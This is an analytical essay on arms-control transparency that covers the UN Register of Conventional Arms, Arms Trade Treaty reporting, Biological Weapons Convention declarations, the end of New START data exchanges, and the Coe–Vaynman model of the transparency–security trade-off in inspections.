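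The Register is a confidence-building measure (CBM), a notification or exchange of information meant to reduce suspicion without limiting arms. UNODA, the UN disarmament office that runs the Register, argues that openness about weapons can prevent misunderstandings, encourage restraint and give early warning of a build-up. But unlike the laggard in Stafford and Trager's bargain, a state loses no benefit by staying silent, because the reports go into an open database that it can read without filing its own.

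### What a state reports

By 31 May each year, states report their exports and imports for the previous calendar year in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The aircraft and helicopter categories include armed drones. Under the "seven-plus-one" formula, states also report small arms and light weapons, from revolvers to portable anti-aircraft launchers.

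Filing can be simple. According to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the diplomatic note inviting that year's reports, an official can submit a report through an online tool or by email. A state with no trade in the seven main categories can file a "nil report". If it expects none for three years, it can tick a box to make the report valid for the whole period.

The database automatically shows what governments enter, and no inspector checks the entries. Outsiders can compare reports, however, because every transfer involves two states. If one country reports exporting 40 tanks to another, the buyer should report importing 40. This comparison is impossible if either state doesn't report, or if a country makes the weapons for itself.

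The Register's normal standard does not require states to report purchases from national production or total military holdings, which are optional background information. If two neighbours each add 100 tanks to their armies in a year, one by importing them and the other by building them, the importer's standard report will show 100 tanks and the producer's will show none. States that depend on foreign suppliers therefore reveal more than states with their own arms industries, which are often more capable.

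Few governments volunteer information about the weapons they buy from domestic producers. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found that only four states had reported purchases from national production in 2021. Groups of government experts have reviewed the Register periodically since 1994, and every group up to 2022 discussed giving domestic purchases a higher status. The only change any of them recommended was a standard form for states that chose to report such purchases.

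The gap may also be growing. UNIDIR notes that many buyers now assemble foreign-designed weapons at home under licence. Since no complete weapon crosses a border, states do not report these as transfers. Even a complete set of standard reports would therefore be a poor measure of the difference in capability between two rivals. It would show how many weapons each had bought abroad that year, but not how many it already had or how well they worked.

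### Who takes part

Participation is well below its level in the early 2000s, but the measured size of the fall depends on when reports are counted, because governments often file after the deadline and early totals can be much too low. The later counts below come from *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the Arms Trade Treaty, a separate agreement that makes reporting compulsory. These counts combine the reports in the Register's database with those on UNODA's website. The earlier counts come from UNIDIR and UNODA.

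| Year of filing | States reporting, earlier count | States reporting, count of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 2002 | more than 120 | – |
| 2022 | 40 | 65 |
| 2023 | 74 | 79 |
| 2024 | 65, later 71 | 72 |
| 2025 | 75 | 76 |
| 2026 | – | 72 |

By the end of August, the Register had received 40 reports for 2022. UNIDIR warned that this would be the lowest level in the Register's 30-year history if no more arrived, but 25 more eventually did. Since then, participation has risen and fallen with no clear trend. The 72 reports filed by August 2026 came from about 37 per cent of the UN's 193 members.

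María Jimena Schiaffino, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the 2024–2025 expert group, said at its opening in December 2024 that participation had reached its lowest level since the Register began. But the General Assembly has noted that participation was higher in 2020–2024 than in 2016–2019. Late reports may explain some of the disagreement. On either account, participation remains below its level around 2002.

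The reports cover much more of the arms trade than the number of reporting states suggests. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the trade by volume, because the largest exporters have reported fairly consistently. According to UNIDIR, all 20 of the largest exporters in 2012–2021 had published export information through the Register or the Arms Trade Treaty, whereas only a handful of them had done so 30 years earlier. But an exporter's report covers only what it sells, so a state can be open about its exports while revealing little about its own forces.

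Participation has long been poor in the Middle East, where many states are large arms importers. Arab governments have objected that the Register leaves out nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which they see as the main imbalance between themselves and Israel. In their view, a complete list of imported tanks would expose their own forces while leaving out Israel's most important weapons. This is a security argument, but it could also serve as an excuse for a government that did not want to report anyway.

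In East Asia, Japan co-sponsored the Register and reports regularly, while North Korea has not been a regular participant. By the usual account, China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had listed arms sold to Taiwan, which China regards as one of its provinces, and resumed about a decade later, once those entries had ended. If that account is right, China was objecting to what another country's report implied about Taiwan's status, and its absence is little evidence of whether it was hiding its own weapons.

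### The 2025 review and the American withdrawal

The 2024–2025 expert group had a mandate to examine how participation in the Register relates to its scope and use. At the opening session, recorded in *Group of Governmental Experts on the continuing operation and relevance*, Ebo (2024) urged the experts to be bold, but the group worked by consensus, so any expert could block a proposal. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted the group's recommended changes to the Register's scope. It also stressed the importance of reporting small arms, but it kept reporting on national production and military holdings voluntary, so states that import their arms still reveal more than states that make their own.

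Some governments have reasons to resist expanding the Register that have little to do with military secrets. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, one delegation supported the Register but was sceptical of expanding it. It recalled that others had used the Register for purposes outside its scope, including arms embargoes. A government that expects others to use its report against it or its customers has a reason to disclose less, even if the report would give an enemy no new information.

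On 7 January 2026, five weeks after the General Assembly's decision, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Register. The order was part of a memorandum covering 66 organisations, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Trump gave no separate reason for leaving the Register, stating only that taking part in or supporting any of the 66 was "contrary to the interests of the United States". For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ceasing to participate or provide funding, as far as the law permits.

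The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), mentions national interests, security, economic prosperity and sovereignty only in general terms. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Withdraws From 66 UN Organizations, Including ReCAAP and UNCTAD* (2026) quotes other statements that criticize "globalist agendas", inefficiency and wasted money. None of these statements suggests that the United States left to conceal a particular military capability.

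Domestic gun politics may have played a part in the US withdrawal. In *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, the National Association for Gun Rights, a lobby group, claimed the decision as a success for its own campaign. It described the Register as part of a UN effort to control American gun owners, and wrongly said that participants must submit reports. The group's claim shows that reporting small arms can create opposition at home, but it is weak evidence of why the government acted.

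The US withdrawal threatens the Register's coverage more than its number of participants. The United States was still the largest arms exporter in June 2026, according to CNA's *US remains world's largest arms exporter, but Iran war strains stockpiles* (2026), so coverage could fall well below the UN's estimated 90 per cent. Buyers can fill some of the gap by reporting American weapons as imports, and the US government publishes notices of major arms sales when it informs Congress. So far there is little sign that other states are following the United States. The 72 reports filed by August 2026 were only slightly fewer than the 75 that UNODA counted for the previous year, and more may arrive late.

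### When reporting is a legal duty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its members to report arms exports and imports each year. It covers almost the same weapons as the Register and has the same 31 May deadline. If states don't report to the Register mainly because nothing obliges them to, nearly all the treaty's members should file their treaty reports.

Many members do not file every report they owe. By late August 2025, they had filed 72 of the 113 reports due for 2024, or 64 per cent (Nijs 2025, *Status of Reporting*). In August 2025, 59 per cent of the members due to report had filed every report they owed, and 20 per cent had never filed one. A year later, late filing had raised the share for 2024 to 69 per cent, and 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025 had arrived, or 61 per cent.

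A member can also meet its obligation without informing the public. Governments may restrict their reports to other members, and the treaty lets them omit commercially sensitive or national security information. In August 2025, 31 per cent of the reports received for 2024 were closed to the public. For 2025 the share was 30 per cent, which left about 49 of the 115 reports due, or 43 per cent, filed and public by August 2026. That is not far above the voluntary Register's 37 per cent.

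The comparison is imperfect because states choose whether to join the treaty, and those that join are probably more willing to report. A reporting obligation also does not bind states that refuse to accept it. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and Trump announced in 2019 that he would revoke the signature, according to TRT World's *Trump rejects UN arms trade treaty*.

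The legal duty does help the voluntary Register in one way. To reduce what UNODA calls "reporting fatigue", treaty members can let the UN reuse their treaty reports as Register reports. For 2025, 41 of the 70 members that had reported by August 2026 gave permission, according to Nijs. Some of them may also have filed with the Register separately, but reusing a report takes a government almost no extra work.

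### Why governments do not report

Producing a reliable report may take many governments a lot of work. Arms imports can involve the army, the police, customs and several ministries, each with its own records. Paraguay told the Arms Trade Treaty's Working Group on Transparency and Reporting that it had trouble combining data from different institutions and reconciling administrative and customs records. Cameroon worked with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to develop a manual for the officials who prepare its reports. Both examples appear in the working group's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026).

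The same report offers stronger evidence for this explanation. The treaty's overall reporting rate has fallen as more countries have joined, many of them without an established system for controlling arms transfers. As of March 2026, the rate for 2024 was 68 per cent overall but 83 per cent among the 61 members that were due to report from the start, which implies a rate of about half among later members.

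| Treaty members | Reports due for 2024 | Received by March 2026 | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 61 earliest due to report | 61 | about 51 | 83% |
| Later members | 52 | about 26 | about 50% |
| All | 113 | 77 | 68% |

Those first 61 members had filed 87 per cent of their reports for 2015, so their rate fell by only about four points. Most of the overall decline therefore came from the change in membership. This supports the capacity explanation but doesn't prove it, because countries that were slow to join may also be less enthusiastic about transparency. Even the early members failed to file about one report in six.

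Lack of capacity is also a weaker explanation for states that have reported before. UNODA says that 175 states have filed with the Register at least once, so about 100 of them had not filed a current report by August 2026. Some may have lost the officials who knew how to report. Training can help in those cases, and UNODA's *Government officials from over 30 countries join workshops about reporting on conventional* (2025) describes online sessions in English, French and Spanish. The number of reports rose from 71 to 75 that year, but the increase is too small to credit to the workshops.

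Some governments write treaty reports but close them to the public. A shortage of staff cannot explain this choice, because they have already collected the data and written the report. The share of closed reports rose from 8 per cent for 2015 to 35 per cent for 2020, and has stayed at 30 per cent or more since. Governments may be protecting commercial contracts or avoiding criticism at home as well as guarding military information.

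States probably have a stronger military reason to withhold their weapons production and holdings than a year's imports, which reveal less about their strength. Only four states reported their domestic purchases for 2021, which fits this explanation, although some states make few weapons and others may have skipped an optional form to save time. Hiding imports is often less useful because, as UNIDIR points out, anyone with a phone can find information on many weapons orders and deliveries.

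A third possibility is that governments see no benefit in filing. Any state can read the open database without reporting to it, and a state that does not file faces no penalty. States with no arms trade would be the clearest test, because they have no transfers to hide and could file by ticking a box once every three years. If such a state still does not file, indifference is a more likely reason than fear or a lack of staff. The published totals do not show how many of the non-reporting states have no arms trade, so the evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Schiaffino gave it some support when she told the expert group that it was crucial, above all, for countries to make more productive use of the Register.

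The mixture of reasons for not filing also prevents unravelling, because a silent government may have a secret arms programme, poor customs records or nothing to report. A state that wants to hide a build-up can therefore stop filing and look like the many others that stay silent for harmless reasons.

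## Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it created no inspectorate to check compliance. Since 1987 members have sent one another yearly declarations about their laboratories and other biological work. Like reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, these are confidence-building measures, and a member that files nothing faces no penalty. They are harder to check than reports of arms transfers because no trading partner files a matching report, and the declaring government may be the only one that knows what a laboratory is for.

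### What members declare

In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military biological laboratory. American officials suspected an accident in a secret weapons programme, while the Soviet government blamed infected meat. The convention lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any investigation there. Disputes like this showed that the convention had no way to verify compliance, and at a 1986 conference members agreed to exchange information to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

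Experts designed the first forms in 1987. In 1991 members reviewed how well the forms were working and added four subjects, including defence programmes and past weapons programmes. The forms have changed little since, except that in 2011 members dropped the one on contacts between scientists.

In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 53 people, 38 from national delegations and 15 independent experts, about the forms. The table lists each subject beside a weakness that some interviewees described.

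| What a member declares | Since | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research centres and laboratories | 1987 | Much work on dangerous pathogens happens in lower-security laboratories that the forms may miss |
| Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1987 | Online services report outbreaks sooner |
| Scientific publications | 1987 | Most are already in public databases |
| Biological defence programmes | 1991 | Governments differ over what counts as defence |
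| Laws and regulations | 1991 | A list does not show how a government applies them |
| Past offensive programmes | 1991 | Governments are unlikely to incriminate themselves |
| Vaccine factories | 1991 | The list may not reveal which sites could switch to weapons work |

The same research can serve peaceful or hostile ends. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, the convention bans any relevant material unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory might grow anthrax to test a vaccine or to develop a weapon, and in either case its government could truthfully declare the same building, staff and bacterium. Quantity used to be a better clue to purpose, but modern techniques allow small-scale work that once required large-scale production.

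Almost any advanced biological laboratory could do dual-use work, so an honest declaration can look alarming. A state can also mislead others with a declaration that consists mostly of true statements. In August 2025 Belarus asked for information about a biotechnology park in neighbouring Lithuania, saying it needed to be sure that no dual-use work was possible there. Even a full declaration of the park's laboratories could not provide that assurance.

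### Why more members are filing

Until 2021, no more than half of the members filed declarations in any year. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), 106 members filed in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. By mid-August 2025, 101 had filed for that year, already 53 per cent of the 189 members and well above the UN Register's share.

Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's small support unit, expected 2025 to set another record for declarations. He reported 102 so far, 14 more than at the same point in 2024. He also said in his briefing, transcribed in the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025), that more members were filing on time and fewer had never filed.

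| | 2020 | 2025, to mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Members filing by the 15 April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| Members filing for the first time | 1 | 9 |
| Members that had never filed | 62 | 35 |

Feakes attributed the rise mainly to outreach and partly to greater interest among members. Since 2022 his unit had run 55 training activities for 1,888 people from 145 member states. A first declaration takes the most work, because officials have to find out which ministries, universities and companies hold the information. In later years they can update the previous form. Of the 128 members that first filed in 2020 or earlier, 88 filed in at least half of the following years, so help with a first declaration may have a lasting effect. But some of these governments would probably have continued without help, and the total had been rising since 2018, before this round of training began.

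Electronic filing probably explains less. The support unit introduced an online platform in 2018 and rebuilt it in 2024, but only 30 of the declarations received by mid-August 2025 came through it. Most governments still sent theirs by email.

Peer pressure may also have helped. The support unit publishes participation figures, and Germany told the meeting that these figures had raised awareness and probably contributed to the increase. Nobody has separated this effect from that of training. Feakes also warned that the progress could reverse if the voluntary donations that pay for most of the outreach stopped.

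Participation totals are a poor measure of how much members disclose. Under an approach promoted by Japan, a government can begin with one form and add others later. It can also tick a box for "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". This makes it easier to start, but a partial declaration counts the same as a complete one in the totals.

### The costs and rewards of filing

In a survey of about 60 national officials in late 2024, a third said preparing a declaration took them more than two weeks, and nearly half said they needed guidance or significant help. Some lacked the legal authority to demand information from other parts of their government. Bhutan argued that small states lack technical capacity more than political will, though Feakes said countries that rarely or never file had told his unit little about why.

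Filing a declaration can also benefit a state even if no one else reads it. Officials interviewed by Shearer and colleagues said the process helped them learn what biological work was happening in their own country, build contacts between agencies and find gaps in their laws. Some poorer countries valued the declarations as a way to attract scientific cooperation and aid. These benefits do not give a state a reason to disclose a secret weapons programme.

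Members can read one another's declarations without filing their own, so free riding is easy. They also disagree about whether they must file. The conference that created the system called the declarations "politically binding", which some governments read as an obligation and others as an encouragement. *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that several delegations at the August 2025 meeting supported making the declarations compulsory.

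### Why the declarations reassure so little

Many of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed worried about missing or inaccurate answers. Some governments may omit information deliberately, while others misunderstand a term, mistranslate it or fail to find the right laboratory. Because there is no formal process for questioning a declaration, readers often cannot tell whether an error or omission was deliberate.

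Few people examine the declarations closely. In the 2024 survey, 7 per cent of the officials said they regularly read other countries' declarations, 34 per cent sometimes did, and 59 per cent hardly ever or never did. The support unit counts declarations but lacks the staff and mandate to analyse them. Governments have to do that themselves, and even wealthy ones tend to look only at neighbours, countries they suspect, or states with similar capabilities.

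Language is another obstacle. Governments may file in any of the UN's six official languages, and one interviewee recalled estimates that translating everything by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the convention's budget. Machine translation is cheaper, but the 2024 platform relied on outside software, so it could offer machine translation only for public declarations.

Most declarations are not public. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 for 2023, excluding duplicates, of which 31 were public. In August 2025 the public share was 35 per cent. Rival governments that belong to the convention can read restricted declarations, so restriction mainly shuts out independent researchers, who could do some of the analysis that governments neglect. Several interviewees doubted that secrecy explained the restrictions, because governments routinely publish similar or more sensitive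 information elsewhere. Some governments may have chosen restricted access years ago and never reconsidered it.

Shearer and colleagues suggest letting governments restrict access to individual answers and publish the rest. They also propose more help for first-time filers, clearer forms, and a central capacity to compare declarations and identify changes from year to year. A friendly process for follow-up questions could clear up ambiguities without implying an accusation, as a formal complaint does. Interviewees warned, however, that asking for more information could reduce participation, and that governments might see attempts to validate their answers as confrontational.

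The study cannot show how common these views are. About half of the invitations to national delegations went unanswered, and most of the countries that took part had long records of filing declarations. Countries with the weakest filing records were probably the least likely to explain their reasons.

### The Soviet and Russian declarations

Russia told the August 2025 meeting that it had taken part every year since the system began in 1987, which makes it one of the most consistent participants. During the first five years, however, the Soviet Union was running the largest known biological weapons programme in history, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes and factories.

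Soviet declarations before 1992 did not acknowledge the country's offensive biological weapons programme. The original forms had no section on offensive work, so a government could accurately declare a weapons laboratory as a research centre without revealing its main purpose. Western governments learned much more from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute who defected to Britain in 1989, than from the declarations.

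In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. Russia's declaration that year was the first to include the new form on past programmes, and in it Russia admitted to offensive work from 1946 until March 1992. The form gave Russia a place to make the admission, but the defection and the collapse of the Soviet government better explain why it did.

American and British officials considered even this account incomplete. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described preparations to produce anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons on an industrial scale. Physical evidence supports part of what he said, though defectors may exaggerate. In 1995 American specialists visited a former Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan, and found equipment built to produce anthrax by the ton. Researchers had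 shown in 1994 that most victims of the Sverdlovsk outbreak were in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory, which contradicted the story about infected meat.

The US State Department has since complained that Russia's declarations do not show whether it destroyed the programme's weapons or converted them to peaceful use. A plan for reciprocal visits by Russia, Britain and the United States broke down in the 1990s, partly over access to military sites. The Soviet case shows that a government can file declarations regularly for years while concealing the activity that the convention bans, but it is an extreme case, and most inaccurate declarations probably have more ordinary causes.

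### Better declarations or verification first

Members tried to negotiate a binding verification system in the 1990s. Because the talks required consensus, they ended in 2001 after the United States said it could not accept the result. In 2022 members created a working group, which also works by consensus, to consider verification again, along with better declarations and several other subjects.

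At the group's August 2025 session, Algeria argued that unverified voluntary declarations cannot settle doubts about compliance. Russia, Iran and the African group also said that declarations were no substitute for a binding system of checks. Suppose observers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret programme. If the country would file the same reassuring form whether or not it had one, the form leaves their estimate at 10 per cent. If inspectors would catch half of all violators and never accuse an innocent country, a clean inspection would reduce the estimate to about 5 per cent.

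Switzerland replied that verification might take years to negotiate, if members agreed to it at all, and that declarations would remain important in the meantime. Better forms could clear up mistaken suspicions between countries that are complying. They could also make lying harder, since a detailed false account gives intelligence agencies and later inspectors more to contradict, but only if somebody reads the forms. Switzerland therefore wanted the support unit to report on the forms' contents as well as their number, and suggested that some forms might eventually become binding declarations within a verification system.

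The two aims are compatible, and Algeria itself called for work on both. But governments also suspect one another's motives. Russia, for example, wants members to declare their military biological work in other countries. Several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues thought this proposal was political and feared it would cast suspicion on legitimate scientific aid. One was interested in the information but could not take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive.

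Calls for verification have also not produced agreement on what it should cover. In February 2026 the United States proposed concentrating on the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise of peaceful scientific cooperation. In December 2025 the group had failed to finish its report, and the annual meeting of members that followed dealt only with procedure. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Russian objections over the participation of observers had kept every annual meeting since 2022 from discussing substance, including the support unit's yearly report.

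Members made more progress at the August 2026 session. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that on the last day they agreed on the whole section about declarations and transparency, after a compromise between proposals to change the forms and proposals for other voluntary measures. They also settled most of the text on what a future group might discuss about verification, which would lead to more talks but would not by itself authorise any inspections. All of this remains provisional until members adopt the entire report. Their last chance to do so under the group's current mandate is a five-day session beginning on 7 December 2026.

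## Nuclear data exchange and the cost of inspection

Under New START, a treaty signed in 2010, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed data on their long-range nuclear weapons for about twelve years. For the first nine, each sent inspectors to the other's bases to check the data. The treaty required the exchange, but no court could enforce it, so it lasted only as long as both governments wanted it to.

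### What the two sides exchanged

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Twice a year, each side gave the other a database of the missiles, launchers and bombers covered by the treaty, with their types, locations and warhead totals. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Between updates, they notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status, exchanging more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023.

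Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front section so that the inspectors could count the warheads. If one missile in ten carried undeclared warheads, ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile. The two countries completed 328 inspections in all.

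Both sides also kept a great deal hidden. Covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more.

Good data did not settle every dispute either. In 2018 Russia declared 527 deployed missiles and bombers with 1,444 warheads, and the United States also declared itself within the limits. But according to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), an explainer from Russian state media, Russia objected that the United States had left out weapons it described as converted, including 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52 bombers. The two governments broadly agreed on which weapons existed, but not on whether the conversions were good enough to stop counting them.

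Unlike the open UN Register, New START gave each side the other's data in return for its own. Because the treaty had only two parties, each could also see at once if the other stopped reporting.

### How the exchange ended

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, complaining that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said Russia could not allow American inspections while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine.

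Putin had some reason for concern, since Ukrainian drones had struck a base for Russian nuclear bombers two months earlier. But Russia also stopped sending data, some of which American satellites could have gathered anyway. The suspension may therefore have been partly meant to pressure Washington.

The United States responded in March 2023 by withholding its own six-monthly data. It still published its overall totals in May and urged Russia to do the same, but Russia did not. In June, the United States stopped telling Russia where US missiles and launchers were and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they were still observing the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), though neither could now inspect the other's forces to check.

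New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but President Donald Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, which refused to limit its much smaller but growing arsenal. The arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of an informal understanding to avoid drastic steps for six months. When those six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, described the two countries as having no arms control and no dialogue about it. In November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

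Some narrower disclosures do not depend on New START. A 1988 agreement requires the two countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so. The United States has published the size of its stockpile, which was 3,748 warheads in September 2023, but Russia publishes no comparable figure. Outside experts estimate that each country has about 4,000 warheads, with roughly 1,700 deployed on long-range systems.

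### When no level of inspection works

Rivals seldom limit their weapons, even when doing so would save both of them money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state can prove that it is not cheating by giving the other side enough access. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because this access may also expose secrets that an enemy could use. They call this problem the transparency–security trade-off.

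Their model has one state that may arm and another that monitors it. In each period, the arming state decides whether to allow inspections and whether to invest in new weapons. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. Once the monitoring state discovers cheating, the deal ends, and it may attack or build up its own forces.

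For a deal to last, cheating has to be a bad bet:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *P*) − *k*

Here δ is how much the states value the next period compared with this one, and *S* is what the deal saves both states compared with its collapse. *N* is what the arming state can expect once it has the new weapons, and *P* is what it can expect if it is punished. The left side is the most the arming state could expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it could expect to gain. Better detection raises the left side.

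Inspections must also be safe enough to accept:

1 + δ*M* − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*M* is the monitoring state's expected payoff from a conflict after inspections have informed it, and *V* is the arming state's expected payoff without a deal. The left side is the sum of what the two states could get by openly abandoning the deal. The monitoring state could exploit what it had learned, and the arming state could expel the inspectors and start arming. The right side is the total value of lasting peace. If the left side is larger, no division of that value can satisfy both states.

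Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes peace worth 10 in total. A conflict would give the monitoring state 4 and the arming state 3, but new weapons would raise the arming state's payoff to 8.5. An attempt to build them costs 0.2 and has a 30 per cent chance of success. Without inspections, the monitoring state would detect 10 per cent of attempts. Each further ten percentage points of detection would shift some value in a conflict from the arming state to the monitoring state, and the table varies that amount. The figures follow from the model's conditions and do not come from the paper.

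| Value shifted per ten points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest safe level of detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 31% | 89% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 45% | 49% | Barely |
| 0.5 | 63% | 41% | No |

If inspections expose nothing else, the two states can always find a deal, no matter how tempting cheating is. As exposure grows, the highest safe level of detection falls. Meanwhile, the level needed to deter cheating rises, because a monitoring state that would do well in a conflict will offer less for peace. In the last row, any inspection strong enough to deter cheating is too dangerous for the arming state to accept.

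### The evidence from three arms races

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz to argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The agency that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of Saddam's personal security, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. Almost all the obstruction occurred at sites like these, and in captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

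This is good evidence of why Iraq obstructed inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided without the trade-off is less certain. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so he had reason to doubt that full cooperation would save him. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered some of his palaces, but the United States still invaded in March 2003.

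Accounts also differ on which enemy Saddam feared. Coe and Vaynman reject the common view that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. But Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American response to his refusal of inspections. If that was true, the trade-off still applied, but with Iran as the enemy.

The period between the world wars is a better test, because the same governments limited some weapons but not others. The great powers agreed in 1922 and 1930 to limit large warships, without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because civilian factories could switch to bombers and conscription could expand an army quickly. France wanted inspections, but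 Britain resisted them and no agreement followed.

British records show that the government wanted to hide its military weakness. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that inspections would also show France how little Britain could do to honour its promise of protection against Germany. These are private documents, so they are less likely than public statements to be excuses.

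Spies could count warships but could not measure them precisely. Germany, for example, told Britain that its battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, when the true figure was nearly 42,000.

A 1951 CIA report described the trade-off almost exactly as Coe and Vaynman do. It said that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would reveal more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which removed the need for inspections. But Soviet missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for weapons and spaceflight, while by SALT I it kept many of its missiles in underground silos.

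The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how changing the procedure can make inspection acceptable. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

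This case supports the theory but also shows how hard it is to test. The Soviet Union accepted inspections partly because its political leaders decided that the military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The danger of inspections may not have fallen, but new leaders judged it differently. If a government's willingness to make a deal affects how dangerous it considers inspections, the trade-off partly results from politics as well as constraining it.

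Governments also have to decide how much detection is enough. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that neither number came from a technical expert. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but how much doubt to accept was a political choice. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

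### Limiting what inspectors learn

A trusted intermediary could in principle remove the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state was complying. But Coe and Vaynman note that each side would have to believe the intermediary was impartial and free of enemy spies. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, yet the CIA reportedly used their visits to contact Saddam's opponents.

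Jane Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that states need "demonstrable control" over what a monitoring tool collects, meaning that it collects only the agreed information and the inspected state can confirm this. A zero-knowledge proof, one method under study for nuclear warheads, can show that two objects match without revealing what either looks like. But to prove that a tool is limited, the monitoring state may have to explain how it works, which may also be secret. No tool can help when the required information is itself dangerous, such as a list of bases to inspect that an enemy could use to choose targets.

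The technology being inspected matters as much as the tool. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises a theory by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about dual-use technology: inspectors need more access when the military version is hard to distinguish from the civilian one, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely integrated into other military and civilian activities. The table applies these two tests to some well-known negotiations.

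| Technology | Is the military version easy to recognise? | Is it widely integrated? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles, 1970s | Yes | No | Limits checked by satellite |
| Warships, 1920s | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspections |
| Nuclear fuel production | No | No | International inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–1989 | No | Yes | No agreement |

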